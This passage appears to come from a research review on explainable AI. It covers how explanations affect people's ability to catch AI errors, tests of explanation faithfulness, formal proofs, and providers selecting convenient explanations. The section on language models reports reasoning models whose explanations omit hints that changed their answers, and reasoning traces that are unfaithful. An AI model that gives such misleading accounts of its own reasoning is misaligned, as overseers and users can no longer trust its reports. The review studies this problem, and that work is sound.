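The paper reports how many judgments were correct (accuracy) and how many of the right answers people accepted (recall). Since half the answers were wrong, accuracy is the average of the share of right answers accepted and the share of wrong answers caught. Therefore

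wrong answers caught = 2 × accuracy − right answers accepted.

For people who saw only the answer, this gives 2 × 53.8 − 60.9 = 46.7%.

| What people saw | Judgments correct | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers caught | False trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 53.8% | 60.9% | 47% | 47.3% |
| Reasoning trace | 60.4% | 76.0% | 45% | 41.9% |
| Summary of the trace | 56.2% | 64.6% | 48% | 43.6% |
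| Argument for the answer | 58.3% | 75.0% | 42% | 43.9% |
| Arguments for and against | 60.4% | 67.7% | 53% | 40.9% |

Four of the five groups caught slightly fewer wrong answers than the 50% expected from flipping a coin, and the fifth caught slightly more. The paper also directly reports how many wrong answers people accepted, and those figures differ from the ones in the table by about a percentage point. In those figures, the group shown only the answer and the group shown the reasoning trace both caught 46%.

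The last column shows false trust, the paper's main measure. It is the number of wrong answers people accepted, divided by all the answers they accepted. It was highest for people who saw only the answer, which conflicts with the claim in the paper's introduction that traces and one-sided arguments "significantly increased false trust" compared with the answer alone.

The formula shows what happened. Out of 100 right and 100 wrong answers, people who saw only the answer would have accepted about 60 right and 54 wrong ones, and people who saw the trace about 75 right and 54 wrong ones. False trust is then

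answer alone: 54 / (60 + 54) ≈ 47%,

reasoning trace: 54 / (75 + 54) ≈ 42%.

The traces seem to have made people more willing to accept right answers without affecting how many wrong ones they accepted. This is a modest benefit, but it doesn't help readers catch mistakes.

The statistical evidence for most of these differences is weak. Palod and colleagues compared every other group with the one that saw arguments for and against the answer. That group judged significantly more answers correctly than people who saw the answer alone (p = 0.032), but did not accept significantly fewer wrong ones (p = 0.156). It did accept significantly fewer wrong answers than people who saw only the argument in favor (p = 0.017). The team made 15 such comparisons, and neither significant result would remain significant after a strict correction for that number. They did not test for a difference between people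 who saw the traces and people who saw the answer alone.

The case against an answer was also weak. DeepSeek R1 solved one integral correctly, and the case against its answer was that someone might misapply a symmetry rule or get a sign wrong. A student could make these mistakes on any such problem, and the model had made neither. Such warnings may remind readers to be careful, but they don't help readers find the error in a particular solution.

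Participants rated the one-sided argument helpful 83% of the time, more often than any other kind of explanation, although people who read it caught the fewest wrong answers. They rated the arguments for and against helpful 72% of the time and the reasoning traces 57% of the time.

### Articles, passages and explanations

Readers are much better at catching wrong answers when they can compare an answer with its source. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) gave 162 people tables of facts that an AI had supposedly extracted from three articles about protecting threatened animals. The tables included where each study took place and what it found. On average, 30% of the entries were plausible but false ones that the researchers had asked a model to write. One entry placed a Scottish study in Alberta, Canada.

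A third of the participants could open the full article. Another third saw the three paragraphs that shared the most relevant words with the entry, chosen by a standard search formula. The rest could not see the article but saw an explanation by a language model that had read it.

Overall accuracy hardly differed, at 85.7% with the article, 83.1% with the paragraphs and 80.8% with the explanation, and the differences were not statistically significant. But people who saw the explanation accepted 86.5% of all entries, compared with 71.5% and 64.7% in the other groups. These figures are enough to work out roughly how many errors each group caught. Let *m* be the share of wrong entries that people accepted. Right entries that people accepted count equally towards acceptance and accuracy, so they cancel out:

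acceptance − accuracy = 0.3m − 0.3(1 − m) = 0.6m − 0.3.

For the explanation, the left side is 0.865 − 0.808 = 0.057, so *m* is about 0.60. People caught the other 40%.

| Supporting material | Seconds per correct judgment | Right entries accepted | Wrong entries caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 46 | 91% | 74% |
| Three paragraphs | 33 | 84% | 81% |
| Explanation by a model | 25 | 98% | 40% |

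Participants who read the explanation worked fastest but caught about half as many errors as those who read the article or the paragraphs. Irons and colleagues found that both differences in errors caught were highly significant. Participants felt equally confident in all three groups, but those who read explanations put more trust in the AI that had filled in the table (5.4 out of 7, against 4.1 with the article and 4.3 with the paragraphs).

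People who used the paragraphs rejected about one in six correct entries. Three paragraphs may not contain everything needed to confirm a summary of a whole article, and people apparently rejected what they could not confirm. When an entry required information from several parts of the article, people were most accurate with the article itself, though not significantly more accurate than with the paragraphs.

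The experiment's design put the explanations at a disadvantage in two ways. First, the researchers told participants that a different AI would check each entry and explain whether it was correct, but they prompted that AI to justify the entry. Participants therefore had good reason to believe they were reading an independent check. The AI sometimes explained why the entry was wrong instead, and the researchers kept those explanations. Second, the analysis left out articles for which people had barely opened the supporting material, so the good results for articles and paragraphs apply to people who look at them.

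### Links and contradictions

Most chatbot users see an answer, an explanation and perhaps some links together. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) separated the effects of these parts. They gave 308 people eight factual questions each, such as whether more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. Fewer than half the people in a pilot study knew the answers. An invented chatbot named Theta answered four of the eight questions wrongly. Its responses came with an explanation, links to sources, both or neither.

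Explanations made people more likely to agree with Theta whether it was right or wrong. Links also increased agreement with its right answers, though by less than explanations did, and reduced agreement with its wrong ones. Of the two, only links helped people tell right answers from wrong ones.

Some explanations contradicted themselves, and people who read these were less likely to accept a wrong answer than people who saw a consistent explanation or none at all. In an earlier session, for example, the real ChatGPT said that Paris had hosted the Summer Olympics more often than Tokyo, and also that each city had hosted them twice. A reader can see that these statements can't both be true without knowing anything about the Olympics. The evidence on contradictions is weaker than the evidence on links, because only 3 of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contained contradictions, and those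 three questions may have differed from the others in other ways.

In the ChatGPT session, 16 people thought aloud as they worked, which showed how checking sources can expose an error. One question asked how many grains of rice would lie on the last square of a Go board if each square held twice as many as the one before. ChatGPT got the size of the board wrong. One participant accepted its answer at first, then looked at the sources, noticed the mistake and corrected it. Kim and colleagues counted 11 cases in which participants reached the right answer although ChatGPT had given a wrong one, and the participants had checked sources in 7 of them. In 4 cases, people who had checked sources still accepted a wrong answer.

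However, people in the main experiment opened links only 22% to 28% of the time, according to *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026). That paper's own study made the evidence easier to reach by always keeping two relevant documents one click away on the same screen. In it, 208 people evaluated an AI fact-checker's verdicts on eight claims, and half the verdicts were wrong. Some participants also read an explanation of the verdict, some read an explanation of how certain the AI was, and some saw only the verdict and a percentage.

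This time, 64% of participants opened both documents for every claim, and only three never opened any. Participants chose to use the AI's verdict 73.4% of the time when it was right and 35.7% of the time when it was wrong. The type of explanation made no significant difference to these rates. One claim was that a windmill could never generate as much energy as it took to build. The documents showed that this was a distorted quotation, and that the original said a windmill on a good site could generate that much energy within three years.

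Warren and colleagues conclude that explanations need not cause overreliance when people have access to the evidence. The result is consistent with that, but every participant had the documents, so there is no comparison group without them. Participants could also choose only between using the verdict and doing more research, and those who chose more research had not necessarily noticed an error. Explanations did reduce checking. Of the people without one, 83% opened every document, compared with 55% and 57% of people who had one.

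### Evidence that doesn't depend on the model

In these experiments, people caught errors best when they could test an answer against something other than the model's own argument. An article or search result helps because the model did not write it, and a contradiction helps because a reader can recognize it by logic alone. A one-sided argument gives the reader nothing to test unless she already knows the subject. Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026) make a similar distinction in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, a review of research on how people handle chatbots' false statements. They suggest that sources make an answer easier to check, whereas an explanation may only make it feel complete. General warnings that a chatbot can make mistakes had weak and mixed effects in the studies they reviewed, perhaps because such warnings give no reason to doubt one answer more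 than another.

Independent evidence helps only readers who can evaluate it. A mathematical derivation contains everything needed to test it, and a mathematician could find the faulty step, but the high school graduates in Palod and colleagues' study mostly couldn't. For readers who can't check the steps, a derivation can make an answer more persuasive without helping them tell whether it is right.

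Links can also persuade readers who don't open them. Kim and colleagues' participants usually didn't click the links, so it is unclear how much of the benefit came from checking. Warren and colleagues suggest that much of it came from the credibility of the linked sites, which the researchers had vetted. In real use, language models sometimes cite pages that don't exist or don't support their answers, and a respectable-looking link could then make a wrong answer more convincing. Warren and colleagues saw a hint of this in their own study. They had removed the names of the sources, and some participants took the presence of statistics as a sign that a document was reliable.

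Most studies record whether people accepted an answer but not whether they checked it, so they can't show how much of the benefit comes from checking. All 18 studies that Blanchard and colleagues list examine reliance, but only six examine checking. A better experiment would include links to pages that contradict the answer, and record who opens them and who notices the contradiction.

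## How can an explanation itself be checked?

A reader can check an AI's answer against an article or a link, but neither shows whether an explanation correctly describes how the model reached that answer. Suppose a bank refuses a loan and tells the applicant that her employment is too unstable. She has changed jobs three times in two years, so she understands the reason and believes it, but the bank's model doesn't use employment history. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (Martens, Shmueli and colleagues, 2025) gives a false reason of this kind as an example of an unfaithful explanation. It warns that a doctor may follow flawed advice because the explanation matches her own understanding of the case, even though the model doesn't match it.

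People can check explanations in several ways, which require very different access to the system.

| Way of checking | Who can do it | Access to the system |
|---|---|---|
| Compare the explanation with expert knowledge | An expert in the subject | None |
| Test whether the explanation is faithful | A developer or auditor, and sometimes a user | Running the model on changed inputs; for some tests, changing its parameters |
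| Prove the explanation | A specialist with a solver | All the parameters |
| Check a cryptographic proof of how the provider computed the explanation | The person who receives it | None, but the provider has to supply the proof |

### Comparing an explanation with expert knowledge

Krutský and colleagues call an explanation verifiable if it contains objective facts that experts can compare with what they already know, even if it isn't intuitive. Suppose the knee model's explanation is that the probability of arthritis rises by 0.03 for every tenth of a millimeter that the gap between the bones is narrower than normal. Most patients would understand little of this, but a radiologist knows that the gap narrows as cartilage wears away and can compare the figure with published measurements.

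Krutský and colleagues treat faithfulness as a separate quality, and want experts to use the explanation to judge whether the model behaves as they would expect. This checks the model rather than the explanation, and it works only if the explanation is already known to be faithful. Otherwise, a radiologist may be approving a sensible description of a model that does something else.

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish plausible explanations, which people find convincing, from faithful ones, which accurately reflect how the model reached its prediction. They argue that human judgment should play no part in testing faithfulness, because anyone who understood the model well enough to judge wouldn't need the explanation. They also reject comparison with reference explanations written by people, since a method has to explain a model's wrong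 predictions as well as its right ones. A faithful explanation of a faulty model should therefore differ from an expert's reasoning. A radiologist might dismiss the heatmap of the metal tag as absurd, even though it accurately shows what the model used.

An explanation that improves people's decisions may still be unfaithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would trust the answers with sensible-looking highlights and make better decisions. The highlights would therefore be excellent for checking answers, even though they would always give a false account of what the model relied on.

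Comparing an explanation with expert knowledge is still an easy way to find something to investigate. If the expert disagrees with the explanation, either the explanation is false or the model is faulty, and someone with access to the model can find out which.

### Hiding, scrambling and comparing

The most direct test of a heatmap is to hide the parts it highlights and run the model again. In the example from the first section, hiding the joint lowered the knee model's probability by only 0.05, while hiding the tag lowered it by 0.55, so a heatmap that highlights the tag is more faithful than one that highlights the joint. The tester can also hide everything except the highlighted part to see whether that part is enough to produce the score.

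Jacovi and Goldberg point out that such tests assume that each part of the input contributes independently. If an X-ray had two tags and either was enough to raise the score, hiding one at a time would change nothing, and the test would wrongly indicate that neither tag affected the score. An image with a gray patch over the knee is also unlike anything in the training data, so the model may be reacting to the patch.

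Another test checks whether an explanation method depends on the model at all. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced a trained network's parameters with random numbers, layer by layer, and checked whether its heatmaps changed. A network with random parameters has learned nothing, so a heatmap that stays the same can't be showing what the original network learned. They also trained networks on images with shuffled labels. These networks could only memorize the training images, so their heatmaps should differ from those of a network trained on the correct labels.

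The simplest method, which scores each pixel by how strongly the output responds to a tiny change in it, passed both tests. Guided Backpropagation, a variant that discards negative responses as it works back through the network, failed because its heatmaps hardly changed when the researchers randomized the parameters. They looked much like the output of an edge detector, which outlines the objects in an image without using a trained model. Two other methods gave mixed results. After the researchers scrambled several parts of the network, the heatmaps still showed the outline of a bird, but which pixels they marked as counting for or against the prediction had become almost random, a change that someone judging by eye could easily have missed.

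*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* changed how researchers evaluate heatmaps, but its conclusions about particular methods are less certain. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used images that contained more than one object, only one of which determined the label, and found that Guided Backpropagation passed. The 2021 paper still accepts that a heatmap is useless for explaining a model it doesn't depend on. Passing is also weak evidence that a heatmap is correct, because a heatmap could change completely when the parameters do and still miss the tag.

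A developer who finds testing too laborious might instead run several attribution methods and see whether they agree, but the methods often disagree. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022) reports that 84% of the data scientists it interviewed encountered such disagreements in their daily work. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), the same research found median rank correlations below 0.5 between methods widely treated as interchangeable, where 1 would mean identical rankings of the features. The problem also affects language models. *Explanation Bias is a Product* (2025) argues that attribution scores for text can systematically favor certain words or positions, depending on the method, the model and even the random seed.

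Some of this disagreement is harmless, because the methods measure different things. Take the bank's formula from an earlier section,

score = 2 × income − debt,

with both amounts in thousands of euros, and an applicant with an income of 42 and a debt of 30. One method might report how much the score changes when each amount rises by 1, which is +2 for income and −1 for debt, so income comes first. Another might compare her with the average applicant, who has an income of 40 and a debt of 10. Then income contributes 2 × (42 − 40) = +4 and debt contributes −(30 − 10) = −20, so debt comes first. Both are right. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* therefore recommends confirming that two methods measure the same quantity before drawing any conclusion from their disagreement. It also cites a proof that no attribution method can have all of a short list of intuitively desirable properties, so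 a better method won't end the disagreement.

Explanations can also differ because the models do. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (Thackshanaramana, 2026) reports that, in tests on 24 datasets, models with the same predictions could have substantially different attributions, especially if one was based on decision trees and the other was linear. Both attributions may still be correct. If people with high incomes usually have low debts, one model may rely on income and another on debt and still approve the same people. But an auditor can't assume that one model's explanation describes another just because the two make the same decisions.

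### Testing language models' accounts of their own answers

A tester can check a language model's explanation by inserting something into the prompt, such as a remark that an expert thinks the answer is B, and seeing whether the explanation mentions it. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) gives the rule that the explanation should mention the insertion if and only if it changed the answer.

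| | Explanation mentions the expert | Explanation doesn't mention the expert |
|---|---|---|
| The remark changed the answer | Faithful | Unfaithful: leaves out a real influence |
| The remark didn't change the answer | Unfaithful: reports a false influence | Faithful |

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), the largest recent comparison, covers only the top row. It tested 12 reasoning models on 498 multiple-choice questions, once without a hint and once with each of six kinds of hint. The hints changed 10,276 answers. The share of these cases in which a model acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7% (Seed-1.6-Flash) to 89.9% (DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale). A model's type and training predicted this rate better than its size did. Because Young counted only hints that changed the answer, a model that mentioned every hint, whether or not it affected the answer, would have scored 100%.

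A user who reads only the final answer may miss most of these admissions. By keyword count, about 87.5% of the models' working notes acknowledged the hint, but only about 28.6% of the answers did. The rates also depend on the classifier. Young ran three classifiers on the same 10,276 cases and got overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. For hints about someone's opinion, two of the classifiers agreed barely more often than chance (a kappa of 0.06). A ten-point gap between models in different studies could therefore come entirely from the classifiers.

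Planted hints are also easier to deal with than ordinary influences. Karvonen and colleagues cite a training method that improved results by 35 percentage points in tests with hints but by only 2 on ordinary benchmark questions. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looked for unfaithful reasoning without planting hints. One sign is that a model answers yes when asked whether one river is longer than another, then yes again when the rivers are swapped, with a different argument each time. Models trained to reason at length did better but were still not entirely faithful.

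Anyone with access to a chatbot can try a related test. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) has a model name an edit to the input that would change its answer, then makes that edit. If the answer stays the same, the explanation was false. Karvonen and colleagues test explanations similarly. In one of their cases, a user asked for a lighthearted comedy about someone "hooked on being accepted" and got a story of psychological decline. According to the explanation, the word "hooked" caused this. When the researchers changed the phrase to "I love being accepted," the story stayed a comedy.

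The result of a single edit is weak evidence because a language model may give different answers to the same prompt, so Karvonen and colleagues sampled 30 responses to each version. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that existing faithfulness tests don't suit language models' explanations, partly because of this randomness and partly because asking for an explanation can change how well a model answers. This objection doesn't seem to justify giving up testing, but it is a good reason to repeat each test many times and report rates.

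Even a faithful-looking trace may not reveal which of its steps mattered. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, measured the importance of a step by stopping a model just before and just after it, and letting the model finish its answer 50 times from each point:

importance = share that reach the original answer after the step − share that reach it before the step.

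In one geometry solution, the model wrote that it might have made an error in setting up the problem, and later that its error might be in the coordinates of point A. The two remarks look alike, but the first had no effect. The second exposed a wrong sign and raised the share from about 52% to about 94%, an importance of 0.42.

Such steps are rare, making up about 2% of the steps in one small model's solutions to mathematical problems. AI judges that only read the text were poor at finding them. The best untrained judge reached about a ninth of the highest score possible given the noise in the measurements. Judges trained for the task reached roughly half of that highest score when the final answer was wrong, but only 10% to 20% when it was right. The team studied the reasoning of models with only 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, which are far smaller than the leading ones. A step that is unimportant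 by this measure may also still be necessary to the argument, if the model was going to write it anyway.

Du and colleagues also found a weakness in the hint test. They gave a small reasoning model 100 moral questions, and the share of traces with at least one step that clearly changed the likely answer was 58% without a hint but only 15% with one. The hint had usually settled the answer before the model wrote any reasoning, so a trace could mention the hint and pass the test even if it had little effect on the answer.

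None of these tests compares an explanation with a known true account of the computation, because researchers rarely have one. They use substitutes, whose results can vary across tasks and models. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) calls validating faithfulness an open problem. A faithful explanation also does not guarantee a correct answer. *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) found no consistent link between faithfulness and correctness across its models and datasets.

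### Explanations with a proof

For some models, a specialist can replace these tests with a proof that an explanation of a single output is correct. The proofs in the earlier section on verification were about a system's behavior. *On The Reasons Behind Decisions* (Darwiche and Hirth, 2020) defines a sufficient reason as a minimal set of the input's features that fixes the output, whatever the other features are. No feature can be left out of a minimal set. *Logic for Explainable AI* (2023) notes that a sufficient reason is also called a "PI-explanation" or an "abductive explanation".

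Suppose that a bank approves a loan if

(a and b) or c,

where a means that the applicant has a steady job, b that she has little debt, and c that she has a guarantor. An applicant has a steady job and little debt but no guarantor, so a = 1, b = 1 and c = 0, and the bank approves the loan. To prove that {a, b} is a sufficient reason, keep a and b fixed and try both values of c:

- a = 1, b = 1, c = 0: approved.
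- a = 1, b = 1, c = 1: approved.

The two cases confirm that a and b are enough. The set is also minimal. If only a is fixed, b and c could both be 0, and the bank would refuse. If only b is fixed, a and c could both be 0, with the same result.

If k of n yes-or-no features are fixed, there are

2ⁿ⁻ᵏ

cases to check. Here that is 2³⁻² = 2. With 30 features and 5 of them fixed it is 2²⁵, or about 34 million, which a computer can still manage. With 100 features it is 2⁹⁵, or about 4 × 10²⁸, which is hopeless. A solver avoids going through the cases one by one by reasoning about all of them together.

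*Bound Propagation meets Constraint Simplification* (2026) describes the usual procedure for a neural network. It starts with all the features fixed and frees them one at a time. Each time, a solver searches for values of the free features that would change the output. If it finds any, the feature just freed has to be fixed again. The order can change the result. If the applicant also had a guarantor (a = b = c = 1), freeing a and then b would leave {c}, while starting with c would leave {a, b}. Both are sufficient reasons, though {c} is shorter. The procedure also can't test each feature separately and then free all the ones that passed. For this applicant, freeing a alone or c alone is safe, but if both are free they could both be 0, and the bank would refuse.

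Researchers have made this faster. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (2025) reduced computing time by 36% to 56% on three standard sets of small images. *FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) uses an approximate analysis that takes less computation and can free many pixels at once without losing the guarantee. On what the researchers call medium- to large-scale networks, it was consistently faster than the best earlier method and found shorter explanations. It also produced the first such explanations for a ResNet, a common type of image network, on small photographs.

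These networks are still far from the largest in use. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (2025) is limited to medium-sized networks of a kind that solvers handle well, and *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (November 2026) reports that solvers still can't handle state-of-the-art ones. For neural networks in general, finding the smallest sufficient reason belongs to a class of problems that computer scientists believe to be even harder than the NP-complete problems described earlier. Choosing a more readable model helps. *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (2026) uses networks that add up a separate contribution from each feature, so the number of solver queries grows only with the logarithm of the number of features. For 1,000 features, the number of queries is closer to 10 than to 1,000.

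For images, the proofs usually cover only small changes. In *FAME*, Boumazouza and colleagues let each free pixel vary within a set range around its original value. Such a proof for the knee model might show that certain pixels fix the diagnosis as long as the other pixels get only slightly lighter or darker. It would not cover a different knee. The reason might also consist of several hundred scattered pixels, which would be true of the model but hard to understand. The proof would be just as valid if the pixels outlined the metal tag.

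### When the provider chooses the explanation

Proving that an explanation is true also doesn't determine which true explanation a person gets. Darwiche and Hirth note that a decision can have a very large number of sufficient reasons. Suppose that c in the bank's rule means that the applicant is a man. A man with a steady job and little debt has two sufficient reasons for his approval, {a, b} and {c}. The bank can give him only the first, and prove that it is sufficient, without revealing that it would have approved any man. If the bank had to disclose every sufficient reason, {c} would show that the rule is biased, even though this man would also have got the loan as a woman.

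*Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) builds a general argument on this kind of choice. It distinguishes cooperative contexts, where the provider and the recipient of an explanation want the same thing, from adversarial ones, where their interests conflict. An engineer debugging her own model wants the most revealing explanation she can get, while a bank that has refused a loan would rather give one that the applicant can't use against it in court.

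They argue that explanations are legally meant to help people trust a decision, contest it or do better next time, and that a false explanation does none of these. But they say a complicated model has no single true reason for a decision to check an explanation against. Many explanation methods are reasonable, and they give different results. The provider can choose the method, its settings, the exact model and often the reference data, which is the set of people the method compares the applicant with. A provider with something to hide can pick whichever combination looks best, and an outsider can't show that the choice was wrong.

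Tests by Bordt and colleagues show how much room a provider has to choose between explanations. On a standard German credit dataset with 20 features, a common type of model had more than 100 different counterfactual explanations for each person. On a diabetes dataset, two models agreed on 94% of their predictions but could give different explanations even where they agreed. In an invented example with two groups, comparing a person with only her own group instead of with everyone moved almost all the importance from one feature to another. Other researchers have shown that providers can also manipulate explanation methods deliberately, but Bordt and colleagues' argument doesn't depend on this, because ordinary choices are enough to change the explanation.

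Even an official examiner can't check whether the explanations have anything to do with the model unless she can run it on inputs of her choice. Bordt and colleagues argue that once she can do that, she should ignore the explanations and test the model for discrimination herself. Her tests may resemble explanation methods, but it matters that she, rather than the bank, designs them.

The argument is convincing where the provider's conduct is in question, and it fits the evidence that direct tests are better than explanations at establishing a fault. It is less convincing for an applicant who only wants to know whether the bank has her details right. A counterfactual the bank picked from a hundred could still show her that the bank has recorded the wrong income, though the bank could equally have picked one that didn't mention income. Bordt and colleagues also limit their criticism to post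 hoc explanations. They expected simple, readable models to leave less room for manipulation, but knew of no research that had tested this in an adversarial setting.

### A proof for someone who can't see the model

A regulator could limit the provider's freedom by prescribing the method, its settings and the reference data in advance. The applicant would still have to trust that the bank had followed the instructions and used the same model for the explanation as for the decision. Courts and authorities can sometimes inspect a secret model, but applicants usually can't. *ExpProof* (Yadav, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) describes a way for applicants to check both things without seeing the model.

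Their system combines two cryptographic tools, a commitment and a zero-knowledge proof. Before any applications arrive, the bank makes the commitment by publishing a string of characters computed from its model's parameters. The string doesn't reveal the parameters, but the bank can't later substitute others that match it. The zero-knowledge proof then shows the applicant that a particular calculation with the committed parameters gave a particular result, without revealing anything else about them.

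The calculation here is LIME, a popular attribution method. It generates a few hundred imaginary applicants similar to the real one, runs the model on each, and fits a simple linear formula to the results. The formula's largest parameters are the explanation. Since the result depends on which imaginary applicants LIME generates, the bank and the applicant each contribute a secret random number to the process, so that the bank can't pick a convenient set. The proof only has to show that the formula is close to the best possible fit, which takes less work than repeating the fitting.

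In tests with 300 imaginary applicants, the bank's computer needed at most about a minute and a half to produce a proof, and the applicant's about 0.12 seconds to check it. The models were tiny, with either two layers of 16 units or five or six decision trees, and used 14 to 23 features. These times therefore don't show how long a proof for a large network would take.

A valid proof shows that the bank ran the prescribed method correctly on the committed model, but not that the method describes the model faithfully or that the model is fair. LIME's linear formula is an approximation, and the proof would be equally valid if the approximation were poor. Yadav and colleagues acknowledge that a provider could train a model to make biased decisions while producing innocent-looking explanations, and that ruling this out would require a further proof about how the provider trained it.

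## Do the goals depend on one another, and where do they conflict?

A loan applicant can check a cryptographic proof about a bank's model without understanding the model. This is hard to reconcile with Langer and colleagues' view that explanations serve every goal by helping someone understand the system.

### Does every goal depend on understanding?

Langer and colleagues describe a chain in which an explanation method produces information, the information helps a person understand the system, and her understanding affects how far the system satisfies her goals. In the knee example, hiding parts of the image produces heatmaps, which show the engineer that the model relies on the tag, so she can tell that it doesn't do what it should. On this view, a method has to produce understanding before it can serve usability, verification or any other goal.

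Context affects the last two links of the chain. A radiologist may learn less from a heatmap when she is short of time. People may also need to understand more when more is at stake, and may care less about the reasons when they get the outcome they wanted. Langer and colleagues cite a 2016 study by Kizilcec in which explanations changed people's judgments of a system's fairness only when the outcome went against their expectations.

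*Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026) reports that context had a similar effect on how much people relied on an AI. The study tested counterfactual explanations that give a range of values, such as "an income between 47,000 and 56,000 euros," instead of a single value. Participants who saw these explanations relied on the AI more than those who saw none, but only when all the information about a case was visible. When the researchers hid key features, every group relied on the AI most of the time, perhaps because participants had little other information to use.

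The chain is most useful for working out where an explanation failed. *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* describes a 2012 study of a music recommender that users could correct. People who received a fuller explanation at the start quickly built sound mental models of the recommender, while the others still hadn't after five days. Improvements in people's mental models predicted how satisfied they were, but the group with the fuller explanation was no better at correcting the recommender. The problem therefore lay in the last link, between understanding and the goal. *Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?* (Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues, 2013) summarizes the same study more favorably, saying that people controlled the recommender better as their mental models improved. Both accounts could be true if individuals who understood more did better but the difference between the groups was small.

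Formal proofs are a harder test for the chain. A hospital manager who doesn't know how a model works can still rely on a solver's proof that the edges of X-rays hardly affect the model's score. Langer and colleagues could reply that she still has to understand what the result means, and that someone else has to understand enough to choose the rule the solver checks. They allow for a go-between, such as a developer who studies a system and explains it to a regulator. But if grasping one true statement about a system counts as understanding it, their claim becomes very weak. If understanding requires some idea of how the system works, the proof is a counterexample, at least to the part of their claim that says people need understanding to tell whether a system meets a goal.

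The experiment with fake hotel reviews is a different kind of counterexample, in which an explanation served a goal without improving understanding. Highlighting random words, which explain nothing about a model, improved performance, one of the 29 goals on Langer and colleagues' list. But persuasion is less safe than understanding. The highlights would have done harm if the AI had been worse than the people.

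### Which goals presuppose which

Zhang and colleagues also think some goals depend on others, but they don't trace every goal back to understanding. They begin by sorting goals along three axes.

| Axis | What it asks | Categories, with some examples |
|---|---|---|
| Target | What does the goal constrain? | The AI system (fairness), the explanation method (faithfulness), the explanation itself (complexity), people (trust), institutions (accountability) |
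| Functional role | What is the goal for? | Gaining knowledge, guiding action, preventing harm, shaping people's experience, moral or legal justification |
| Mode of justification | On what grounds should anyone accept it? | Measurable facts (accuracy), usefulness for something else (intuitiveness), ethical values (fairness), norms that govern other requirements (legal compliance) |

The axes help show who has to act and which arguments are relevant. If a hospital wants a fair model, it has to change the model, and it can't justify unfairness just by saying the model is fast.

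Zhang and colleagues next draw a graph in which an arrow from one goal to another means that the first must be in place before it makes sense to pursue the second. They then check whether each goal has a clear definition, a formal expression, a working method and a way to measure success, and treat whatever is missing as a research task.

Zhang and colleagues' first case is human oversight, where people must reject harmful inputs and correct a system's errors. The final goals are responsibility and performance. A responsible overseer needs to know enough about the situation, be able to affect the outcome, control her own actions and have intentions that fit her role. Working backwards from these conditions, the researchers arrive at 17 goals. For example, the overseer needs explanations she can understand and act on in time, so the explanation method has to be accessible and fast. They also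 note that goals can be achievable separately but hard to combine. Most methods for the goals on their graph rely on feature attribution, but explanations in terms of human concepts are better at suggesting what to do.

The second case is a legal audit that a system must pass before a company can sell it. The final goals are legal compliance and informed consent, which depend on properties of the system such as fairness, privacy and robustness. According to the graph, before an auditor can judge any of these properties, she needs explanations that she can access, understand and use to discover something about the system.

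Of this report's four goals, only understandability appears in either graph. It appears in both, and Zhang and colleagues class it each time as needing further work. They say people discuss it widely but that it lacks a precise definition. The list of abilities from the section on understanding could serve as one, since a researcher can test whether "the overseer can predict when the model will fail". Usability itself is missing, but two of its three parts, effectiveness and efficiency, appear as separate goals. Verification may be missing from the audit graph because the whole audit is verification. It is harder to explain why the oversight graph leaves out verifiability, because an overseer who can't tell right answers from wrong ones can't correct errors.

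Some of the dependencies are also doubtful. A model can withstand small changes to its input whether or not anyone explains it, yet the oversight case makes the AI system's robustness depend on the robustness of its explanations. Stable explanations might instead help someone find out that the model is robust. The audit case is clearer because it concerns what the auditor can establish. But it still seems too strict to make understandable explanations a precondition for everything else, since an auditor can test a bank's model on pairs of applicants without any explanation.

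Zhang and colleagues say that the graphs reflect their own interpretation, that other experts could draw them differently, and that nobody has tested them on a large scale. Experiments can test single arrows, though. In Baer and colleagues' experiment with highlighted graphs, people's predictions were close to guessing when the highlighting overlapped with the true stretch by 70%, and hardly worse at 55%. Understanding therefore seems to depend on faithfulness, but further losses seem to matter little once faithfulness is low. The results were inconclusive on whether a smaller loss, to 85%, mattered. Even with exact highlighting, only 14 of 51 people could name the pattern the AI used, so faithfulness alone wasn't enough. Some people predicted well but described the wrong pattern.

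### Meeting one goal and missing another

Even where one goal helps another, it doesn't guarantee it:

- A radiologist may understand exactly what a heatmap of the joint means and still have no way to tell from it whether the patient has arthritis.
- A solver can prove that several hundred scattered pixels fix the knee model's diagnosis, although nobody can say what those pixels have in common.
- Tintarev and Masthoff's participants preferred personalized descriptions of cameras but judged the cameras less accurately with them.
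- Comparing two hundred heatmaps can lead an engineer to the metal tag, but a radiologist with a patient waiting has no time to do it.

Meeting one goal can work against another. In the first apartment experiment, the visible two-feature model was the easiest to predict, but seeing how it worked made people worse at correcting an inflated price.

### Does an explanation have to be faithful?

Krutský and colleagues want every explanation to be faithful, whatever its use, and consider an unfaithful one useless at best. Fok and Weld call faithfulness "largely irrelevant" when a person has to make a single decision with an AI's advice. They care instead about whether the explanation lets her check the answer.

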